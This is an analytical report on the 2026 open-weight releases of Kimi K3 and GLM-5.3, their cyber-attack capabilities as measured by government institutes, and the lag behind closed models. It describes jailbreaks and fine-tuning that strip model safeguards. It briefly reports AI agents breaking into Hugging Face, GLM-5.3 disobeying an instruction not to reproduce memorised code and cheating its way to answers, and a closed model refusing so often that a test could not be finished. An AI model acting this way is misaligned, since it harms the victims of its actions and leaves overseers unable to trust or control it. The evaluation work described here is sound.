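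Many of the predictions were about business. A supporter of open models told MarketWatch that without them, closed companies would decide who gets which technology. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, called K3 a good model but considered one of OpenAI's better and cheaper. The fear of misuse came partly from a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month. Experts told Axios that open-weight models would be able to do the same within months. Rob T. Lee, of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, said in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that removing an open model's guardrails was "trivial".

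This time American officials acted before Moonshot had released the weights. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. The next day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that if the government confirmed the theft of intellectual property, it might impose sanctions or put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with the foreign firms on it. China's commerce ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and accused the United States of "AI hegemony".

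Also on 23 July, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found K3 well behind the best closed models at attacking computer systems but ahead of GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had finished testing a week after launch, but they ran a narrower set of tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. For a fuller assessment, they would have needed better access from Moonshot or the model's weights.

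Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as scheduled, saying that they would lower barriers to AI, encourage innovation and give users more privacy. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that day that seven hosting companies were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price. An American order against Moonshot would by then have been too late to keep K3 within one company, though it could still have deterred American hosts and customers.

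Besides the industry letter of 24 July, a separate group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed the threatened sanctions, Caixin Global reports. The official complaint was mostly that Moonshot had obtained K3's abilities through distillation, which is a separate issue from whether the model was dangerous. The institutes' findings gave little support for stopping the release because of dangerous capabilities. K3 still lagged the closed models in hacking, and the institutes had not tested its abilities in biology.

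### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, less than three weeks after K3's weights were released. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement comes from post-training. According to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026), Z.ai used dozens of times as many environments for long tasks as before and trained for much longer. Z.ai also suggested that it was still far from the limit of what this base model could do.

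*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Each environment is a simulated workspace in which the model attempts a task. In one, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system was running slowly, speed it up and prove that the results had not got worse. Z.ai's developers could not build enough environments by hand, so they had AI agents build many of them. Another agent acted as grader. Z.ai tested each grader on a correct solution and on an untouched or unfinished one, and used its verdicts only if it accepted the first and rejected the second. The verdicts served as rewards for reinforcement learning.

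In its card, Z.ai calls the resulting hacking skill "emergent" and says it grew "faster than we expected". This is only partly accurate, because the company had deliberately let the model practise security tasks and rewarded it for finding flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai did not intend the larger gain, which was in turning flaws into working attacks. On one test of that skill, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score but remained well behind the best closed models.

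The base model had been public since June, so Z.ai was withholding only the product of its own post-training. In principle, another organisation with enough computing power and skill could have trained GLM-5.2 in a similar way without waiting. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was only 37 days old when a much more capable model with the same base appeared.

### What Z.ai held back

Z.ai said it would publish GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of tests and security work. The stated aim was to limit the model's usefulness for attacks while keeping its value for defence. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) took his comment from Reuters.

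Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, 杨 reports. According to eWeek, Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners and trained the model to refuse malicious requests. The delay in releasing the weights therefore affected people who wanted to run or modify the model on their own machines, while Z.ai could still earn money from everyone else. The company needed that income, as its finances were "completely unsustainable" according to Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea. Its shares fell nearly 4% that day.

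ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the organisations that tested the model with Z.ai. By the day of the announcement, Z.ai had listed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. ChinaTechNews describes more than a thousand of them as medium to high risk, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes a similar number as high or critical, which is considerably more alarming. Axios also credits the finds to Z.ai's GLM models in general rather than to GLM-5.3 alone.

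Two weeks was close to the usual wait for a Chinese developer, and Moonshot had taken 11 days with K3. But it was a change for Z.ai, which had released GLM-5.2's weights three days after launch. Before the tests were finished, Z.ai announced roughly when the new weights would arrive. Making the release depend on the test results would have been stronger evidence of caution.

The delay did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family with about 320 billion parameters. Z.ai published its weights under the MIT licence while the flagship's were still to come, according to DeepLearning.AI. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the flagship 94,403 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, though these figures do not show how much of the flagship's hacking skill Flash shares.

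### Reactions to GLM-5.3

The best-known warning came on 17 August, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name GLM-5.3, but DeepLearning.AI reports that he linked to its launch page.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had begun giving only trusted defenders access to its strongest hacking abilities, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Brockman argued that open-weight models were now only a few months behind, which left defenders little time. He urged companies to scan their own systems with AI immediately, starting with whatever faces the internet, but did not ask Z.ai to cancel the release. He expected AI to make software more secure in the long run.

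Brockman recommended the tools OpenAI sells for this work, though he acknowledged that competitors had some too. He also admitted that the Hugging Face break-in had shown that OpenAI underestimated what its models could do to real systems. That admission supports his warning about attackers, but it also weakens the case for relying on a developer's private tests, since OpenAI knew its models better than any outsider and still misjudged them.

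Guillermo Rauch, head of the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried GLM-5.3 as a bug scanner, and he expected its low price to make it "a boon for defensive security work". Lambert found the improvement in scores astounding and called the model a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities, Knight reports. Z.ai wrote that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, but acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release.

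When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Hugging Face benefited directly from having a less restricted model, but it is less clear that it needed published weights, because a closed developer could have given a verified victim access to a less restricted version.

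DeepLearning.AI suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat. It pointed out that in the July tests K3 never managed to run its own code on a target, the most serious outcome in that benchmark. This offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher than K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests.

### The release of GLM-5.3's weights

Z.ai announced the release on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. noze, an Italian technology company, dates the weights to 25 August, so Z.ai may have uploaded the files a few days before announcing them. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Li Zixuan, an executive at Z.ai, as saying that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

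The licence allows almost everything, including fine-tuning and commercial use. Its one special condition is the security review, which applies only to companies that have more than $10 billion in revenue and sell access to models. Z.ai decides what the review involves. A company that only builds the model into its own product is exempt. The condition covers the largest cloud providers, which already have big security departments, but exempts small hosts with fewer resources to detect misuse. It may serve Z.ai's commercial interests better than public safety.

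Within days, users had published several compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware, and one set had been downloaded 74,544 times by 2 September.

### How much time authorities had

The table counts the days between the launch of each model and the publication of its most capable weights.

| Model | Launch | Weights public | Days between | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 | Nothing |
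| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | Early March 2023 (leak) | About 7 | Two senators wrote to Meta three months after the leak |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 0 | Italy blocked the app 10 days later |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 0 | The White House had encouraged open models |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 3 | CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the weights appeared |
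| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 | UK AISI and CAISI published first results 4 days before the weights appeared |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 | The US government was still preparing its policy on open models |

Only GPT-2's release left an authority months to respond, but in 2019 no law covered frontier models and no government had an institute to test them. By 2026 several governments had such institutes, but developers gave them only days to test a model. If CAISI had started testing GLM-5.3 at its launch and taken as long as it did with GLM-5.2, it would have finished about a week after the weights came out.

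A quick test is also of limited use if nobody can act on the result. UK AISI and CAISI evaluate models but cannot block a release. The European Commission can restrict a model, but it gained that power six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. It sent its first letters to developers only four days before Z.ai announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which left no time for an evaluation.

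The Chinese government was in the best position to delay K3 or GLM-5.3, because both developers are in Beijing, but it gave no sign of wanting to. According to GZERO Media, Xi Jinping argued in July that China's more open approach is a fairer alternative to closed American models. The Beijing government celebrated K3 two days after its launch in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). American and European officials were trying to influence companies whose own government approved of their actions.

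### Which predictions came true

Predictions that published or leaked weights would spread quickly were right every time. LLaMA was running on laptops within weeks, and seven companies were hosting K3 on the day of its release. Predictions that others would soon catch up with a withheld model have also been mostly right. The Brown students matched the size of GPT-2 in six months. In June 2026, Tang said that Z.ai would probably have an open model rivaling Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. In August, GLM-5.3 came within a few points of Fable on general tests, although it was much weaker at building attacks.

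Financial predictions were less reliable. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares over DeepSeek R1 expected cheap models to reduce demand for chips. Demand grew even as models became cheaper to train and run, and six months after the sell-off Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

The predictions of serious harm are the most important ones and the hardest to check. By OpenAI's own account, its fear about GPT-2 did not come true in the months before the full release. Machine-written spam and propaganda became common later, but people had much better models by then. The senators' forecast about LLaMA is hard to check for the same reason. Fraudsters now use AI widely, but within months of the leak they could choose between LLaMA, its successors and several closed services, so it is impossible to say how much of the fraud the leak caused.

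Brockman's forecast about GLM-5.3 is too vague to be plainly wrong, because he did not say how fast threats were growing before or what acceleration would look like. The wave of serious software vulnerabilities that made Lambert reconsider his views in October is consistent with the forecast. But defenders also report vulnerabilities, and attackers and defenders were also using closed models. The July forecast that an open-weight model would be able to repeat the Hugging Face break-in within months is more precise. Someone could test it by giving such a model the same task in a secure copy of the systems.

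Z.ai's models found thousands of software flaws, which shows that they are useful to defenders and gives some support to Z.ai's promise of better defence. But Z.ai and its partners found the flaws it listed in August before anyone else had GLM-5.3's weights, and a closed developer that scanned the same software could have claimed the same benefit. Evidence for publishing the weights would have to come from defenders who used them for something the hosted service did not allow.

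### What a few famous cases can show

These seven releases are well known because people argued about them, so they are not a fair sample. Developers have published thousands of models without any public dispute, including most versions of Qwen, Gemma and Granite. If those releases were harmless, a list of famous cases makes open weights look more dangerous than they are. The list could also understate the danger, since criminals may have done more harm with a less famous model simply because it was convenient.

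Models that developers decided to withhold are even easier to miss. In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after discussing the risks with OpenAI and others. His decision is known because he wrote about it. A company that cancels a release after an alarming internal test has good reasons not to disclose it, so nobody can count how often caution has prevented a release or compare the withheld models with the published ones.

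The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without a given release. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, some attackers would have used K3, some would have tried to trick a closed model, and some might have trained GLM-5.2 further. Recent models have also come out too close together for anyone to measure the effects of each one. K3's weights had been out for 32 days when GLM-5.3's were published, and K3.1 Pro followed ten weeks later.

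Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict. If enough companies had followed Brockman's advice in August and repaired their systems, attacks might not have increased, and his prediction would have looked exaggerated. Similarly, the absence of serious misuse after OpenAI held GPT-2 back could mean that the model was never dangerous, or that nine months of publicity gave people time to prepare. The Brown students' copy is some evidence for the first explanation, since it was freely available for more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and no wave of misuse followed.

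## What evaluations of released models found

Controlled tests avoid some of these difficulties because an evaluator can give several models the same tasks under the same conditions. They can measure what a model can do and how far it trails the best closed models, but not how much harm its release has done.

### How to measure a capability lag

To measure a capability lag, an evaluator runs open-weight and closed models on the same tasks, finds the closed model with the most similar score to the open one, and counts the time between the two release dates. If an open-weight model released in June does as well as a closed model released in February, the lag is four months.

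The measured gap between released and closed models depends heavily on the tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 with several closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on nine tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. GPQA Diamond alone would show almost no lag, because both models are near the top of its scale. CAISI also keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train on it.

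CAISI therefore combines many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human examinations. The method assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points is a tenfold change in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10 and solves the task about 9% of the time.

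The method uses one number to represent everything a model can do in a field. This works less well for a model like GLM-5.3, which is about as good as the best closed models at finding software flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

The measured lag also depends on the dates chosen. Closed developers use their models internally before launch, so a lag counted from the day the closed model first worked would be longer. For a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders, one could argue for a much shorter lag, since the general public never had the closed version.

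### UK AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed public measurement of open-weight models' lag in hacking ability. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

One part of the study tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. UK AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 were suited to a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 to an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months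 earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched the progress of Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older.

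UK AISI combined these results into a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was more than seven months.

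The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The institute also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. The narrowing since 2025 rests on two models in 2026, so one unusually good release from Z.ai could account for much of it.

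### What the attacks cost

Open-weight models were much cheaper to run in the same study. The figures below use the developers' advertised prices. UK AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
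| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated attempts can partly make up for a model's weakness. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and an 88% chance in twenty. This only helps when failed attempts have no serious consequences for the attacker. The simulated network imposes no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network, nineteen failed break-ins would probably attract attention.

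### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly ran the same network test on Kimi K3 in July. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the whole attack, the best of them in six or seven out of ten attempts.

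K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can complete the attack. Ten attempts are too few to show much about how often it would succeed, since the result is compatible with a true success rate of less than 1% or more than 40%.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and models have to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

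These distances look large for a lag of only a few months, but the best closed models had just improved very quickly. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of hacking task the best models could handle doubled roughly every eight months up to mid-2025. At that rate, a model four months behind could handle tasks 71% as long as the frontier model's, and one seven months behind 55%. If the doubling time fell to four months, those figures would be 50% and 30%. The difference in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same or shrinks.

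In July, UK AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August.

### GLM-5.3's hacking ability

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, 20 days after Z.ai announced the release of the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. They quote CAISI's conclusion that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written news summary, Anthropic found it almost as good as Mythos Preview at this work. That would put GLM-5.3 about four months behind Mythos Preview.

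Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the finding supports Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the general public, so the finding is worth comparing with results from elsewhere. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body that doesn't sell models, ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and published the results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports them alongside the scores from CAISI and Z.ai. The table converts all these scores to percentages of the maximum and adds CAISI's July results for the other models.

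| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute | 21% | 52% | 33% | not tested |
| CAISI | 21% | about 61% | 38% | 57% |
| Z.ai | 24% | 54% | no figure | no figure |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is the highest partly because CAISI gave the model three tries at each task and kept the best. Z.ai's model card also describes pooling the model's results from three rounds, while the Japanese institute allowed one try. CAISI's July report mentions no best-of-three rule, so CAISI's scores of 61% for GLM-5.3 and 57% for Mythos Preview may not be comparable. Even so, three evaluators with different interests got scores between 52% and 61% for GLM-5.3, close to Mythos Preview's score, so accepting Anthropic's claim about exploit-building does not require trusting Anthropic.

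By August, however, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 78% in Z.ai's own comparison, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on 8 of the 41 tasks, and on 7 of those it achieved arbitrary code execution. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one task, and GLM-5.2 did not reach it on any. The testers ran the submitted code to check that it worked, so a plausible description of an attack received no credit.

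The institute nearly reported the opposite, because in its first run GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 never called the tool that submits an answer for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings for how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. It does not know which change mattered most. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from the institute's earlier round of tests, so the comparison may favour GLM-5.3 somewhat, though CAISI's higher score for Opus 4.8 is also below all three results for GLM-5.3.

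A less careful evaluator could have told the public that GLM-5.3 was harmless. The Japanese institute's previous note had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced attack skills had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That note was published on 2 October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for five weeks.

The results for longer attacks were less alarming, because the lag was longer for a whole attack than for a single skill, as it had been for GLM-5.2 in the British tests. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to move through a simulated network in several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The first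 closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

GLM-5.3 was also cheap to run. In the Japanese tests it used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the lowest level of attack, but each success cost $3.70 on average, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8. All 41 tasks cost $679 and took about 74 hours. Le Fil IA reports that in Anthropic's tests the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. If that is right, Z.ai's two-week delay gave less protection than it seemed to, because it did not cover Flash.

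### How often safeguards failed

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the simulated test. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their usual safeguards. However, Anthropic chose both the techniques and the models, and it had a chance to block any technique its researchers already knew about. The comparison shows that GLM-5.3 is easier to misuse than Claude, but a determined attacker might still get past Claude's safeguards. UK AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested.

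Other evaluators reported similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability in both fields.

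CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 are more mixed. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks did little to change this. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without stating a criminal purpose. The second result matters more in practice, because criminals have no reason to reveal their purpose. CAISI's findings probably differ from SaferAI's because the two organisations worded their tasks differently.

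GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

Closed models also vary a great deal. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request.

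CAISI and UK AISI switched off the closed models' external filters when they measured ability in the joint tests, because they wanted to know the most each model could do, but the public uses those models with the filters on. For a criminal whom Anthropic's filters would stop, an open-weight model that is four months behind may be the best hacking tool available. The lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore a poor measure of how much a release adds for such a person, though it is a good measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

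### The lag in general ability

Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar to those for hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. For models released up to October 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, using outside data rather than UK AISI's own tests. More recent estimates are lower. Raschka estimated a gap of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Hugging Face put the leading Chinese models two to five months behind closed ones.

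| Model | Evaluator and test | Closest closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking tests combined | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
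| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, exploit-building | Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, multi-stage attacks | GPT-5.2 | 8 months |

The estimates of the general gap come from different tests and different models, so the newer figures don't establish that it has halved since 2025. The lowest estimates may also be too low. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard programming tests, but on CAISI's private programming test it was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. An index built mostly from public benchmarks may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

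### How much time a lag leaves

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders with access to it can start finding and repairing the weaknesses it exposes before an open-weight model has the same ability. The table shows the time available minus the time a defender needs. The 10-month column uses the upper end of the lag UK AISI measured through most of 2025.

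| Time the defender needs | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare | 7 months to spare |
| 6 months | 2 months late | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare |
| 9 months | 5 months late | 2 months late | 1 month to spare |
| 12 months | 8 months late | 5 months late | 2 months late |

A software company that can test its product and release a fix in three months finishes in time in every column. A hospital that needs nine months to replace old equipment would barely have finished in time in the best case of 2025, and would now be two to five months late.

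The table assumes that the defender starts on the day the closed model appears. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An organisation outside the programme had to wait for someone else's repairs or for another model. With a four-month lag, an organisation that waited two months had only two months left.

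A regulator could use closed models as an early warning in the same way. A lag of four to seven months is about 120 to 210 days. The EU's AI Office sent its first letters 22 days after it gained its powers. At that speed, it would have roughly 100 to 190 days left to get answers, run tests and decide what to do. That might be enough for an authority that already has the powers and staff, but it is too short for a new law. Even California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, on top of the time it spent in the legislature.

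The regulator would also have to know which developer to contact. Testing Mythos Preview in April could have shown that an open-weight model with similar skills was likely by the autumn, but not that it would come from Z.ai. Planning around the average lag would be a mistake, because the first open-weight model to catch up is the one that matters. A cautious regulator would assume a lag of four months or less.

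### What these tests leave out

The simulated networks are undefended. "The Last Ones" has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for triggering an alert, and its designers deliberately included a path to the target. The V8 tests omit the sandbox, which in a real browser confines an attack to one part of the program. A model could pass these tests and still fail against a well-run company, though it could do better against one where nobody reads the alerts.

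Memorisation may also inflate the scores. The flaws in ExploitBench and their fixes are already public, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source code, and memorised code played some part in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can easily spot what has changed. In a separate test, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did so. Memorisation does not help a model find an unknown flaw in a company's private software. It is less of a problem for estimates of the lag, because closed models behave the same way.

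There is much less evidence about biology. UK AISI's study of the lag and the joint test of K3 covered only hacking. SaferAI's tasks and CAISI's questions did cover biology, but neither involved laboratory work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which people without a scientific background used frontier models to write plans for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Producing a virus would still take much more than a workable plan. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in biology as well, the current ones should give about as much help as the closed models of 2025, but nobody has published a direct test of that.

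Evaluators test a model as the developer released it, but users can keep improving it. In July, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai raised the score to more than 50% by further training the same base model. CAISI's result was correct for the version it tested but greatly underestimated what someone with those weights could build. Few outsiders have Z.ai's computing power or skill, so most would achieve much less. Better tools can also raise a model's performance without any training. In late 2024, UK AISI found that the best outside software for running models as agents raised the average success rate on a common programming test by almost 40%. A low score on the day of release is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to publish, though a high score is strong evidence that it already has the ability tested.

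## Experiments on removing and hardening safeguards

Any lasting protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights. Researchers test such protection by simulating an attack. They train a copy of the weights further on harmful material and measure how much of the unwanted behaviour or knowledge comes back.

### Stripping trained refusals

In 2023, several research groups showed that modest fine-tuning could remove a model's trained refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few harmful examples can be enough. Fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may unintentionally make it less safe.

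*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes one explanation from 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" to abilities the model already has. On this view, a model that has learned to refuse questions about toxins still has the chemistry it learned in its original training, and a little more training removes the wrapper.

Some researchers hoped to get round this with unlearning, further training meant to delete particular knowledge from a finished model. In experiments from 2024 onwards, fine-tuning quickly brought the knowledge back. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who propose defences often say their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked them, even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a small batch of examples.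 A batch can contain a dozen examples or more, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but several hundred steps still take little time or money.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before 2025, developers of open-weight models usually estimated the danger by checking how often the finished model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that this measures only the model as released. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, they fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking.

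OpenAI researchers played the part of an attacker modifying one of the company's models, using OpenAI's best training methods. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They trained another on biology with access to web search, and a third on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

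After the biology training, the harmful version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's rough estimate of expert performance on a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, while the public version scored zero because it refused to answer. The harmful version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse on one of the company's own biology tests, and lower on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

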